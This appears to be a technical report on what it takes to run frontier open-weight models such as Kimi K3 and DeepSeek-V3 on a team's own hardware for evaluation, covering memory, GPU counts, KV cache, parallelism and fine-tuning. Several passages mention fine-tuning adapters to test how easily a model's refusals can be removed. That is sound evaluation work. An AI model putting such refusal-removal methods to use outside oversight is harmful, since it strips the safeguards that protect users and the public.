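# The engineering work of running frontier AI model weights outside the developer's infrastructure

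## What model weights are and what else is needed to run them

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts over vast amounts of text until the model can predict and then generate language. The model is defined by its weights and its architecture, which specifies the calculations it performs with them. Leading American developers keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers and give customers access only to the output. Other developers, notably Chinese companies, post their weights for anyone to download.

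A government team that wants to run its own experiments might download a model's weights or get them under an agreement with a developer. The weights are files that can't run on their own. To get answers from them, the team also needs code that carries out the architecture's calculations, a tokenizer that turns text into numbers, the prompt format the model saw in training, suitable sampling settings, software that serves requests, and machines with enough accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs). *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) separates a model's own components, such as code and weights, from the infrastructure around them, such as GPUs and user interfaces. A developer who shares "the weights" may provide only one component and none of the infrastructure.

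### What the files hold and what they leave out

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a useful example because its documentation is public. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total weights in 93 layers. One user's copy of the model stores the weights in 96 numbered files of about 17 gigabytes each, or about 1.6 terabytes in all. The files use the safetensors format, which stores named arrays of numbers and no executable code.

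Nearly all of those numbers belong to small sub-networks called "experts". Every layer but one has 896 of them. The dimensions on the card allow a rough check. If each expert consists of the usual three matrices, each 3,584 by 3,072, it has about 33 million weights, so 896 experts in each of 92 layers have about 2.72 trillion in total.

The arrays have names and shapes, but the architecture code determines the order in which to multiply them and everything that happens between the multiplications. For example, attention is the operation through which a model relates each piece of text to what came before. K3 uses one kind of attention in 69 layers and another kind in 24, and code that applies the wrong kind produces nonsense. Developers of open models often ship the architecture code alongside the weights. The download page for K3's successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives loading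 commands with a switch named trust_remote_code, which permits the loading software to run the publisher's Python code. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American that users of open-weight models may not know whether they "phone home" with data. The weights can't open a network connection by themselves, but the code shipped with them can, so a careful team reads that code first and runs it on machines with no outside connection.

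The tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and assigns each its number in a fixed vocabulary (160,000 entries for K3). The wrong tokenizer produces gibberish, so the mistake is obvious. Mistakes in the prompt format are harder to notice. A chat model is trained on text in which special markers separate the user's words, the model's reasoning, its calls to outside tools and its final answer, and it works best when prompts follow the same layout. Moonshot AI trained K3 with its earlier reasoning included in the conversation, and therefore asks users to pass back every previous reply in full. The card gives an example in which the user requests three random numbers, the model lists five in its reasoning and reports three, and the user then asks for the other two. If the serving software has removed the reasoning, the model will still reply fluently, but it will make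 up the two numbers.

The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software draws the next token from those probabilities. Sampling settings control this draw. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, while top-p can exclude the least likely ones. For its published scores, Moonshot used a temperature of 1.0 throughout, a top-p of 0.95 for single-step questions and 1.0 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and the maximum reasoning effort. A team that leaves different defaults in place is testing a somewhat different system from the one Moonshot scored.

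### One request from prompt to answer

Serving software, also called an inference engine, makes these parts work together. Inference means running a trained model. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used engines. The K3.1 Pro page gives a single command for starting vLLM, but that command sets off a good deal of work in the software.

Suppose a tester asks the model to find the flaw in a piece of code. The engine puts the question into the prompt format, and the tokenizer converts it into perhaps two thousand tokens. To process the prompt, the engine runs all of these tokens through the layers together. This stage, called prefill, uses the accelerators efficiently because they can work on many tokens at once.

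In most layers, each token passes through attention and then through the experts. A small routing component scores the experts and sends the token to the 16 best matches out of 896, plus two shared ones. This design is called a mixture of experts. K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for any one token, just under 4 percent, which greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the storage, since the next token may need different experts and all of them have to stay available. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026), a survey of model designs, describes the drawbacks as operational, because routing leads to irregular memory access that GPU software handles poorly, and the operator has to keep any single expert from becoming a bottleneck.

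At the end of prefill, the engine samples the first token of the answer. In the second stage, called decode, the model generates the rest one token at a time, and each token requires a new pass through every layer. To avoid recomputing the whole prompt for each new token, the engine stores the intermediate results that attention will need again, the "keys" and "values" of every earlier token. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text, which matters for a model that accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens. When the model produces an end marker, the engine turns the tokens back into text and separates the reasoning from the answer. If the output contains a tool request, the engine must also recognize it and pass it on in a form other software can act on.

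No single accelerator can hold a model of this size. Running it takes at least one node, and often several. A node is a server that usually contains four or eight accelerators joined by fast links. A copy of the K3 card on a Dell page lists one compatible platform, Dell's XE9780 server with Nvidia B300 GPUs, which is expensive data-center equipment. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home, says of K3.1 Pro that being able to download a model is very different from being able to run it.

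### Three levels of running a model

"Running the model" can mean at least three things, and the effort differs a lot between them.

**Producing correct text** is the least demanding. The copy loads and answers prompts as the developer's own service would, allowing for the randomness of sampling. Fluency alone is weak evidence of this, as the random-number example suggests.

**Completing a full evaluation suite** requires the model to get through hundreds or thousands of tasks, many of them long and full of tool calls, without crashes or silent truncation. It also requires an evaluation harness, which is software that sets the tasks, runs the model's tool calls in isolation and scores the results. According to the footnotes to Moonshot AI's benchmark results, K3 scored 67.5 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE with Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 with a different one. On the company's internal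 coding benchmark, it scored 72.9 or 73.7 depending on the harness. These differences are small, but Moonshot knows its model well, and a newcomer's configuration errors could easily lower the score by more. The test may also need to be adapted to the hardware. For SWE-Marathon, whose tasks include GPU programming, Moonshot used Nvidia's H20 chips and a version of the benchmark with software images, performance thresholds and reference solutions recalibrated for them.

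The most demanding level is **reading activations or fine-tuning**. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text, and researchers read or alter them to study how the model works. Fine-tuning means training the model further, for instance to find out how easily its refusals can be removed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort outside testers' access into three grades in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as token probabilities, and fine-tuning on the tester's own data. White-box access adds all activations and gradients (which show how each weight should change in training) and lets the tester choose what the fine-tuning optimizes. They argue that white-box methods can expose dangerous capabilities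 that testing with prompts misses entirely.

Grades of access describe what a developer permits. A team that holds the weights is permitted to do anything with them but is limited by what its software supports. An inference engine built for speed normally discards activations as soon as the next layer has used them, and fine-tuning requires training software and extra memory for the gradients. A team can therefore have a model's complete weights and still, perhaps for months, be able to test it only as a customer would.

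In the rest of this report, a "first experiment" is the first test run on self-hosted weights whose result the team has reason to trust. A demonstration in which the model chats sensibly does not qualify, nor does a benchmark score from a copy that nobody has compared with the original. A faulty copy tends to do worse than the original, so the team may conclude that the model lacks a dangerous capability when they have only broken that capability in their copy. Charnock and colleagues call such a miss a false negative, and reducing false negatives is one of the main reasons they give for deeper access.

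### Open weights and closed weights

The largest open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Kimi K3 and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in early November. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, about 104 billion of them active at a time, the same as K3 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). 刘 (2026), in *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, reported at the October launch that it was still the world's largest open model by number of weights. DeepSeek-V3, which Guruprakash and Krithika list among the flagship models of 2024, has 671 billion weights, with 37 billion active. The largest open models have grown about fourfold since then.

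An open release of this kind includes much more than the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) covers configuration files, inference and training code, and documentation. According to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, the company also published a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure. Other firms then do part of the porting. For K3.1 Pro, Huawei announced support on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems through SGLang and a version of vLLM. The public usually does not get the training data or the development history, which is why Landay insists that "open weight" and "open source" are different things. The model can be run without the training data, but its test results are harder to interpret because testers cannot easily check whether it saw the questions in training.

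Public support can also lag behind a release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training that shapes behavior. 问舟 notes that Moonshot also replaced some of the full-attention layers with a sparse kind that needs less computation on long texts, so an engine that can run K3 still needs code for the new layers. On Hugging Face, the site that hosts the files, users of the earlier Kimi K2.5 reported an error about the engine not supporting the model's architecture, requests that fail under a particular version of vLLM, and tool calls that the software does not recognize. These are the kinds of faults to expect, although the discussion thread titles do not show how common they were.

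Closed models come with none of this. Guruprakash and Krithika's 2024 comparison lists a parameter count for every open model family and for none of the closed ones. They write that OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4 and its successors, and that Anthropic has not published architectural details of the models it deploys. An outsider therefore cannot work out how many machines to order. A government that received the weights of a closed model would also need the architecture code, the tokenizer, the prompt format and probably the developer's serving software, some of it written for chips the government may not own. Experience with open models is the best available guide to how much work this would take. Running closed weights would probably take at least as much work, unless the developer sent a working package and people who know how to run it.

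### What access governments have now

For closed models, governments currently rely on access that developers agree to give. The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on pre-release evaluations and research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that testing may continue after release and that developers may provide models with safeguards reduced or removed. These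 terms determine which version of a model officials test but not where it runs, so a developer can switch off a model's refusals and still keep all its weights on its own servers.

An executive order of June 2, 2026 asks developers for access up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners, R&D World (2026) reported. Participation is voluntary. The White House finalized a testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, wrote that the range of models the framework covers was still unknown. Governments can also lose such access. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed press reports that Washington had blocked British officials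 from testing advanced American models and then reversed the decision.

Time is another constraint. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for such models treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. A team with its own copy could keep one fixed version for as long as it liked, repeat its tests and examine the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues would not necessarily send the team the weights, because a developer can offer some grey-box and white-box methods through a controlled interface that keeps the weights on its own servers, where they are harder to steal.

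The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in mid-September that the two were still pressing their leaders for a vote, arguing that industry-led evaluations are not enough. The Speaker of the House had signaled no action on AI before a recess lasting past the November election, and President Trump dismissed the need for such laws. Under a mandatory program, the developer would keep the engineering work if officials could require only access to a running model, but most of it would pass to the agency if they could require delivery of the weights.

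## How much memory and how many GPUs a frontier model needs

Memory largely determines the minimum hardware for a large model. Accelerators are fast only when the numbers they need are in their own high-speed memory, so operators normally keep every weight there, along with whatever the engine stores as it runs:

*memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache + working space*

Each of a model's parameters, or weights, takes 2 bytes of memory at 16 bits, 1 byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantization. GPUs also need working space for intermediate results, buffers for traffic between GPUs, and their own software.

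Not all of a model's weights have to fit in GPU memory. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the model's developer, reports that an engine called KTransformers runs the complete model at nearly 20 tokens per second on a roughly $10,000 server with one consumer GPU. The engine keeps most of the weights in ordinary system memory. That is fast enough for one person typing questions, but far too slow for an evaluation with thousands of long tasks.

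### Weights against the memory of one node

The reseller Source Code lists 80 GB of memory for Nvidia's H100 and 141 GB for the H200, so eight-GPU nodes have 640 GB and 1,128 GB respectively. Among newer nodes, the DGX B200 has 1,440 GB (NVIDIA, 2026) and the DGX B300 has 2.1 TB (NVIDIA, 2025). An earlier B300 datasheet listed 2.3 TB (NVIDIA, 2025), but the lower figure is safer for planning.

At 8 bits, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take 671 GB, which barely fits in the roughly 680 GB of usable memory on a node of eight H100s. That memory figure is based on Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a cloud vendor's log of running Kimi K3, which shows 79.19 binary gigabytes usable per GPU. It is higher than the node's nominal 640 GB because the "80 GB" label on each H100 counts binary gigabytes, which are 7 percent larger than decimal ones. The weights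 would leave only about 1 GB per GPU for everything else, which isn't enough to run the model, so the practical choices are two H100 nodes or one H200 node. At 4 bits, the weights take about 336 GB, and vLLM (2026) reports that two 288 GB GPUs can hold them.

A model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 GB at 8 bits. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured the files of Kimi K2, a model of this size, at 958.52 GB, which fits on an H200 node with some room to spare. At 4 bits, a trillion weights should take 500 GB, but the user guide for the Discoverer supercomputer lists the 4-bit version of K2's successor, Kimi K2.6, at 594 GB and the 16-bit version at about 2 TB. vLLM's deployment recipe, *Kimi K2.6*, lists either eight H200s or about 640 GB of total GPU memory as the requirement.

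By the formula, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights at half a byte each come to 1.4 TB, which would just fit on a B200 node. But the actual files take up 1,560.94 GB by Hyperstack's count, which is too much. The model card's dimensions help explain the difference. K3's number format, MXFP4, adds an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, so each expert weight takes up 4.25 bits, and the roughly 2.72 trillion expert weights take up about 1,446 GB. The remaining 115 GB could hold about 57 billion other weights at 16 bits each, for a total of 2.78 trillion, close to the advertised number.

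The table shows the smallest number of eight-GPU nodes whose combined memory exceeds the weights alone, using the labelled capacities.

| Model and format | Weights | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 8 bits | 671 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 trillion weights, 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6, 4 bits | 594 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 1,561 GB | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
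| Kimi K3, 16 bits | 5,600 GB | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Published deployments of K3 nearly match its row in the table. SGLang's guide to running Moonshot AI's model specifies one B300 node, two B200 nodes, two H200 nodes or four H100 nodes. The H100 setup needs a fourth node because the model doesn't divide evenly among 24 GPUs. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes the model as barely fitting on the single B300 node. These are minimums for running the model at all. For efficient service, Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators.

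An agency negotiating for a closed model's weights should therefore ask for the size of the files as well as the parameter count. File size will still matter on NVIDIA's next generation of hardware, Rubin, because the preliminary specification for an eight-GPU node lists 2.3 TB of memory, barely more than a B300 node has.

### The KV cache for one request and for a hundred

In DeepSeek-V3, each of 61 layers adds 576 numbers to the KV cache for every token, at 2 bytes each:

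*576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token*

A request with 100,000 tokens of text, perhaps a large code repository, needs 7 GB of memory. A hundred such requests at once need 703 GB, more than the weights take up. DeepSeek designed the model to use little memory per token. Zhao and colleagues list 516 KB per token for Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B, which would need 52 GB for one such request and 5.2 TB for a hundred.

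K3 needs even less cache memory because only 24 of its 93 layers keep a growing cache. If each of those layers also stores 576 numbers per token, a token takes 27,648 bytes. Logs from two operators match that figure to within 1 percent. Hyperstack's engine set aside 3.62 binary gigabytes for 140,352 tokens, and a Hugging Face user who described a deployment on 16 H200s reported 7.95 binary gigabytes for 308,608 tokens. At that rate, one 100,000-token request takes 2.8 GB, a hundred take 276 GB, and one request at K3's million-token limit takes 29 GB.

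Those figures count one copy of the cache, but in the simplest way of splitting K3 among GPUs, every GPU keeps a full copy, according to Moonshot AI's section of the SGLang documentation. The hundred requests would then take 2.2 TB on a B300 node, which is more than the node's total memory. The roughly 540 GB left after loading the weights would hold about 24 requests at most. Other arrangements split the cache and avoid most of this duplication.

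K3's other 69 attention layers each keep a fixed-size summary for each request. According to vLLM, a single layer's summary takes as much space as the growing cache needs for a few thousand tokens, so even a short question takes substantial memory. In one SGLang configuration for a B300 node, the space for these summaries limits the engine to 101 simultaneous requests.

A server's context limit can be larger than the number of tokens its memory can hold. Hyperstack advertises its 32-GPU cluster as serving K3 with the full million-token context, and the server reports that limit. But the log shows cache space for only 140,352 tokens, shared among all requests, so a million-token prompt would not have fitted. The reported limit sets the maximum length of a request but reserves no memory for it. A team planning long-context tests should check the cache size in the startup log.

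### Why reading is limited by arithmetic and writing by memory

A GPU can perform only so many operations per second and read only so many bytes per second from its memory. The H100 peaks at about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations and 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or roughly 590 operations for every byte read.

An 8-bit weight takes up one byte, and each token that uses it needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition. When the model writes an answer for one user, the GPU therefore performs only two operations for each byte of weights it reads. The arithmetic units are idle almost all the time, so memory bandwidth limits decode speed.

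In prefill, the GPU uses each weight it reads for many prompt tokens. In a model that uses all its weights for every token, about 300 tokens are enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, and arithmetic then limits the speed. A mixture of experts needs more tokens, because each expert processes only some of them. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so it needs about 9,500 tokens for the average expert to receive 300.

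The arithmetic also gives a minimum prefill time. Processing a 100,000-token prompt through DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active weights takes 7.4 quadrillion operations, or about half a second on eight H200s at their peak rate. Attention adds a few times that much work at this length, because the work it requires grows with the square of the prompt's length.

### An upper bound on speed for one user

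Because decode has to read the active weights once for every token, dividing bandwidth by bytes gives a ceiling:

*tokens per second ≤ total memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights*

DeepSeek-V3 reads 37 GB of 8-bit weights per token. An H200 node can read 38.4 TB per second, which allows about 1,040 tokens per second. A B300 node can read 64 TB per second, which allows about 1,730.

K3's ceiling on a B300 node is probably about 470 tokens per second. It has 104 billion active weights, and only the experts are in 4-bit form. The 16 experts chosen in each layer add up to about 49 billion weights, or 26 GB. The other 55 billion active weights take up 111 GB if they are at 16 bits, as the file size suggests, so the GPUs read 137 GB per token. Counting all the active weights at half a byte each would give only 52 GB and a ceiling of 1,230 tokens per second, which is probably much too high.

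The measured speed is lower still: on eight B300-generation GPUs, vLLM measured 111 tokens per second for a single user, about a quarter of the corrected ceiling. Using 16 GPUs doubled the ceiling but raised the speed only to 118, so reading the weights can't take most of the time. In every layer, the GPUs also have to exchange results and start a series of small programs, and extra memory bandwidth does little to shorten either step. Older chips can fall much further short of the ceiling. The Hugging Face user got 16.8 tokens per second from 16 H200s, about 3 percent of their ceiling, and blamed the conversion of 4-bit weights for hardware that can't multiply them directly.

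The bound assumes one token per pass through the model. Speculative decoding can produce several per pass, because a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. With it, vLLM reached 331 tokens per second on the eight GPUs.

The network between machines can limit generation speed more than memory does. Zhao and colleagues give an example for DeepSeek-V3 in which each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, over links that carry 50 GB per second. Sending tokens to their experts and collecting the results takes 121 microseconds. Each layer needs two such exchanges because the system alternates between two half-batches. Over 61 layers, the exchanges take 14.76 milliseconds per token, which limits generation to 67 tokens per second however fast the memory is. With links of 900 GB per second, the theoretical limit is about 1,200 tokens per second,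 though they had not tested it.

### Testing the arithmetic on DeepSeek

In *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, Mazurek and Schreiber (2025), of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, used a detailed version of this calculation to predict DeepSeek's decode speed on hardware they had not tried. They considered attention and the experts separately. For each, they calculated the time to read the data and the time to do the arithmetic, and kept the longer of the two. They then added the results to get the total computation time. If communication between GPUs could run alongside computation, they took the longer of the communication and computation times. Otherwise, they added the two.

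Their model also shows what happens as more users share the machine. Each user's next token needs 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, and users' choices overlap. If the choices are random, N users need on average

*256 × (1 − (31/32)^N)*

different experts. That is 8 for one user, about 163 for 32 users and 252 for 128. With 128 users, the GPUs read nearly all 671 GB at every step. An H200 node could do that at most 57 times per second, so each user would get no more than 57 tokens per second instead of 1,040. Together, though, the users would get about 7,300. An evaluation that runs many tasks at once therefore uses the hardware much better than a researcher chatting with the model.

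Mazurek and Schreiber compared their predictions with measurements from their own 32 H100s and from two systems the SGLang team had tested, one with 72 H100s and one with 48 B200s. Speeds calculated from peak hardware figures alone were considerably too high, so they assumed that communication takes 1.25 times as long as the ideal, attention arithmetic 1.5 times, expert arithmetic 1.3 times and memory reading twice as long, and added a further 10 percent to both kinds of arithmetic. The predictions then agreed reasonably well with all three systems. They admit that the corrections are somewhat arbitrary and may be a leading source of error. The same corrections worked on three quite different clusters, which supports the method, but all three ran the same model on Nvidia chips with heavily tuned software, so I would not expect the same factors to carry over to a new closed model in its first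 weeks on unfamiliar machines.

With 32 concurrent requests, the real system was faster than predicted because real text activates fewer distinct experts than random selection would. Beyond 1,024 requests, the system ran out of cache memory and had to evict some requests. The prediction doesn't account for these evictions or for prefill.

Dividing a model's weights evenly across GPUs also underestimates the memory each GPU needs. Subtracting DeepSeek's weights from the memory of 32 H100s leaves 59 GB per GPU, but Mazurek and Schreiber put the space for KV cache at roughly 20 GB. About 11 GB of the difference is attention weights, which their setup copies onto every GPU. In decimal units, K3's weights took about 64 GB on each of Hyperstack's 32 H100s, compared with 49 GB if split evenly, and 110 GB instead of 98 GB on each of the 16 H200s. Adding a third to the file size before calculating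 the number of nodes would have covered the weights in both K3 deployments, but the KV cache needs additional memory.

A software fault can make a model use more memory than a formula predicts. The Hugging Face user first tried an early version of vLLM, which loaded 130 GB of weights onto each of 16 H200s. Using 32 GPUs should have halved the amount on each, but it fell only to 127 GB, apparently because the loader was copying a large part of the model to every GPU instead of dividing it. That left too little memory for useful work. The same files loaded properly in SGLang, so the hardware estimate had been correct.

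### Why fine-tuning needs far more

Training needs memory for several numbers per weight. A common recipe, which combines 16-bit arithmetic with an optimizer called Adam, stores:

- the weight itself (2 bytes) and its gradient (2 bytes)
- a more precise copy of the weight, so that tiny changes don't get lost in rounding (4 bytes)
- two running averages of past gradients, which Adam uses to set the size of each step (8 bytes)

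Full fine-tuning therefore needs 16 bytes per parameter, not counting activations. DeepSeek-V3 would need 10.7 TB, or ten H200 nodes, although one node is enough to run it. K3 would need 44.8 TB, or 22 B300 nodes with 176 GPUs. Storing the optimizer's averages in fewer bits lowers the total, but full fine-tuning of a model this size still needs a large cluster.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this memory use by leaving the original weights unchanged. It trains only a pair of thin matrices added beside a large one, called an adapter, whose product is a correction to the large matrix. One of K3's expert matrices measures 3,584 by 3,072 and has 11 million weights. An adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) has about 106,000, just under 1 percent as many. Adapters on every expert would still have 26 billion trainable weights and need some 420 GB of training memory. Adapters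 on only the weights outside the experts would need a few gigabytes.

This works in practice on K3. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, trained adapters on the 4-bit model with reinforcement learning, using the same GPUs for training and for generating answers. In a 12-hour run, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 43.3 to 76.7 percent. A government team testing how easily someone could remove a model's refusals could probably start with adapters on the machines it already uses for inference. Failing to remove the refusals with adapters would be weaker evidence that they are hard to remove than failing with full fine-tuning, because adapters allow a narrower range of changes.

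### Copying and loading the files

Moving terabytes takes planning but little time on a fast connection. At full speed, K3's 1.56 TB would take about three and a half hours over a 1-gigabit link and 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit one. The H200 nodes described in Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* have 400-gigabit links, which could transfer the files in about half a minute if the disks at both ends were fast enough.

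Hyperstack's download took 32 minutes, at an average of 0.8 GB per second. Each of its four nodes needed its own copy, so the cluster downloaded 6.24 TB. The nodes' main disks held only 96 GB, so the files had to go on a separate 6.3 TB disk. Before starting the engine, the operators ran a script to check that all 96 weight files were present and to add up their sizes. For weights that arrive from another organization, checking a cryptographic hash of each file would be better, since it also catches altered contents.

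The engine then copies the weights from disk into GPU memory. This took Hyperstack a little over five minutes, and the server was ready 11 minutes after launch. The Hugging Face user, who loaded from a shared file system, waited 13 minutes, 11 of them for the weights. Most changes to the engine's settings require a restart, so a team that tries ten configurations in a day will spend about two hours waiting for restarts.

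## How one model is divided among many GPUs and machines

Serving software can divide a large model among GPUs in several ways, and most big deployments combine them. The methods differ in what each GPU stores and how much data the GPUs exchange while the model runs. For example, an operator might have four GPUs and a small model with four layers. Each layer has an attention step followed by eight experts, and each token uses two of those experts.

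### Four ways to split the same model

Tensor parallelism splits every matrix across the GPUs. Each GPU holds a quarter of the attention weights and a quarter of every expert, in all four layers. All four GPUs work on the same token at once, and each produces a partial sum for every number in the output. They then perform an all-reduce, an exchange that adds up the partial sums and gives every GPU the totals. Each layer needs one all-reduce after attention and another after the experts, so the small model needs eight per token. No GPU can continue until the exchange finishes, so a slow link delays all four GPUs each time.

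*Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026) found that these exchanges could take 30 to 40 percent of the time needed to generate a token, even inside a single node of eight Nvidia A100s. The links ran at only about a quarter of their nominal bandwidth because the messages were so small that most of the time went into starting and coordinating each exchange.

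Pipeline parallelism divides the model between layers. GPU 1 holds all of layer 1, GPU 2 holds all of layer 2, and so on, and each GPU passes its result to the next. A token needs only three transfers, so a slow link does much less harm. The drawback is idle time, because with a single request only one GPU works at any moment. Mirzaei and Mitra give the idle share for P GPUs in a row and W pieces of work passing through them:

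*idle share = (P − 1) ÷ (W + P − 1)*

The four GPUs are idle 75 percent of the time with one request and 9 percent of the time with 32. But even a full pipeline doesn't speed up decode much. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) timed a typical decode multiplication for 32 requests at 0.614 milliseconds. Halving the number of requests, as a pipeline does when it splits a batch, only reduced this to 0.574 milliseconds, because the GPU still had to read the whole matrix. Halving the matrix, as tensor parallelism does, reduced it to 0.359 milliseconds.

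Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and gives every GPU two of the eight experts in each layer. If the router picks experts 3 and 8 for a token, the software sends the token's activations to the GPUs that hold them, 2 and 4 (the "dispatch"), and then collects and adds up their results (the "combine"). Each layer again needs two exchanges, but the data goes only to the GPUs that need it. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates that expert parallelism sends at most as much data as simple tensor parallelism, and usually far less. A slow link delays every layer. An expert that the router picks often also causes delays, because a layer can't finish before its busiest GPU does.

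Data parallelism puts a full copy of the model on each GPU. The GPUs answer different requests and don't exchange data, so the speed of the link between them doesn't matter. A frontier model is too large to fit on one GPU, but a team with two large enough nodes can run a copy on each and double the number of tasks it runs at once.

Operators of mixture-of-experts models often use a partial version of data parallelism called data-parallel attention. They copy only the attention weights to every GPU, let each GPU store the KV cache for its own requests, and divide the experts by expert parallelism. This avoids the duplicated caches that limited Kimi K3 to about 24 long requests on one node. The duplication occurs because tensor parallelism normally splits attention heads among GPUs, while DeepSeek's type of attention compresses the keys and values of all heads into one shared set of numbers,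 so every GPU needs the full set.

### The cost of each exchange

Links between GPUs inside a server are much faster than links between servers. For servers with eight H100s, *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) gives 450 GB per second per GPU over NVLink, Nvidia's connection inside the server, and 50 GB per second over the network between servers. The fixed delay before any data moves is also longer between servers, about 27 microseconds compared with 6 inside a server.

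DeepSeek designed its model around the gap between NVLink and network speeds. On its H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink, NVLink was about four times as fast as the network between nodes. Zhao and colleagues explain that the router therefore chooses each token's eight experts from at most four nodes. The software can send a token across the network once per node, then forward it over NVLink to the other GPUs there.

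When DeepSeek-V3 runs on 16 GPUs, each GPU sends 3.3 MB per token, and all 16 together send 52 MB. Between steps, the model represents a token as 7,168 numbers, which take up 14,336 bytes at 16 bits each. In a ring, a common form of all-reduce, each of n GPUs sends 2(n − 1)/n times that amount, or 26,880 bytes for 16 GPUs. Each of the 61 layers performs two all-reduces, for a total of 122 per token.

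With expert parallelism, a token's eight chosen experts are on about 6.5 different GPUs on average if the router chooses at random. The software sends the token to each of those GPUs at 8 bits per number and gets a result back at 16 bits, for a total of 21,504 bytes per GPU in each layer. Over the 58 layers that have experts, this adds up to about 8 MB per token.

When a model serves only one user, the amount of data exchanged between GPUs hardly affects communication time. In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, Liu (2026) measured the network of a cluster with two nodes of eight H20s, a GPU that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. Each all-reduce took about 33 microseconds to start. Each token requires 122 all-reduces, so these delays add up to 4 milliseconds per token, while moving the data takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. The delay was the same inside a node as between nodes, and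 Liu attributes it to the software that launches each exchange.

Liu then calculated limits for a DeepSeek model of this size on the 16 GPUs:

| | Tensor parallelism | Expert parallelism with data-parallel attention |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent per token, all GPUs | 52 MB | 8 MB |
| Exchanges per token | 122 | 116 |
| Starting delay per exchange | 33 µs | 60 µs |
| Starting delays per token | 4.0 ms | 7.0 ms |
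| Upper limit on speed for one user | 205 tokens/s | 85 tokens/s |
| Simultaneous requests of 8,192 tokens | 70 | 644 |

The first row follows from the calculation above. The limits are theoretical because Liu had not yet run the two layouts side by side. Tensor parallelism is better for one user partly because all 16 GPUs share the work of reading the attention weights. With data-parallel attention, the GPU that handles the request has to read all of those weights itself.

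An evaluation may still need the slower layout, data-parallel attention, if its requests are long. Without it, the memory that holds 70 requests of 8,192 tokens holds only five of 100,000 tokens, a length an agent can easily reach on a long software task. Data-parallel attention could raise that to about 50 on the same cluster. A team that plans many long agent tasks should therefore try this setting early, though it isn't needed for short question-and-answer tests.

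### Popular experts and spare copies

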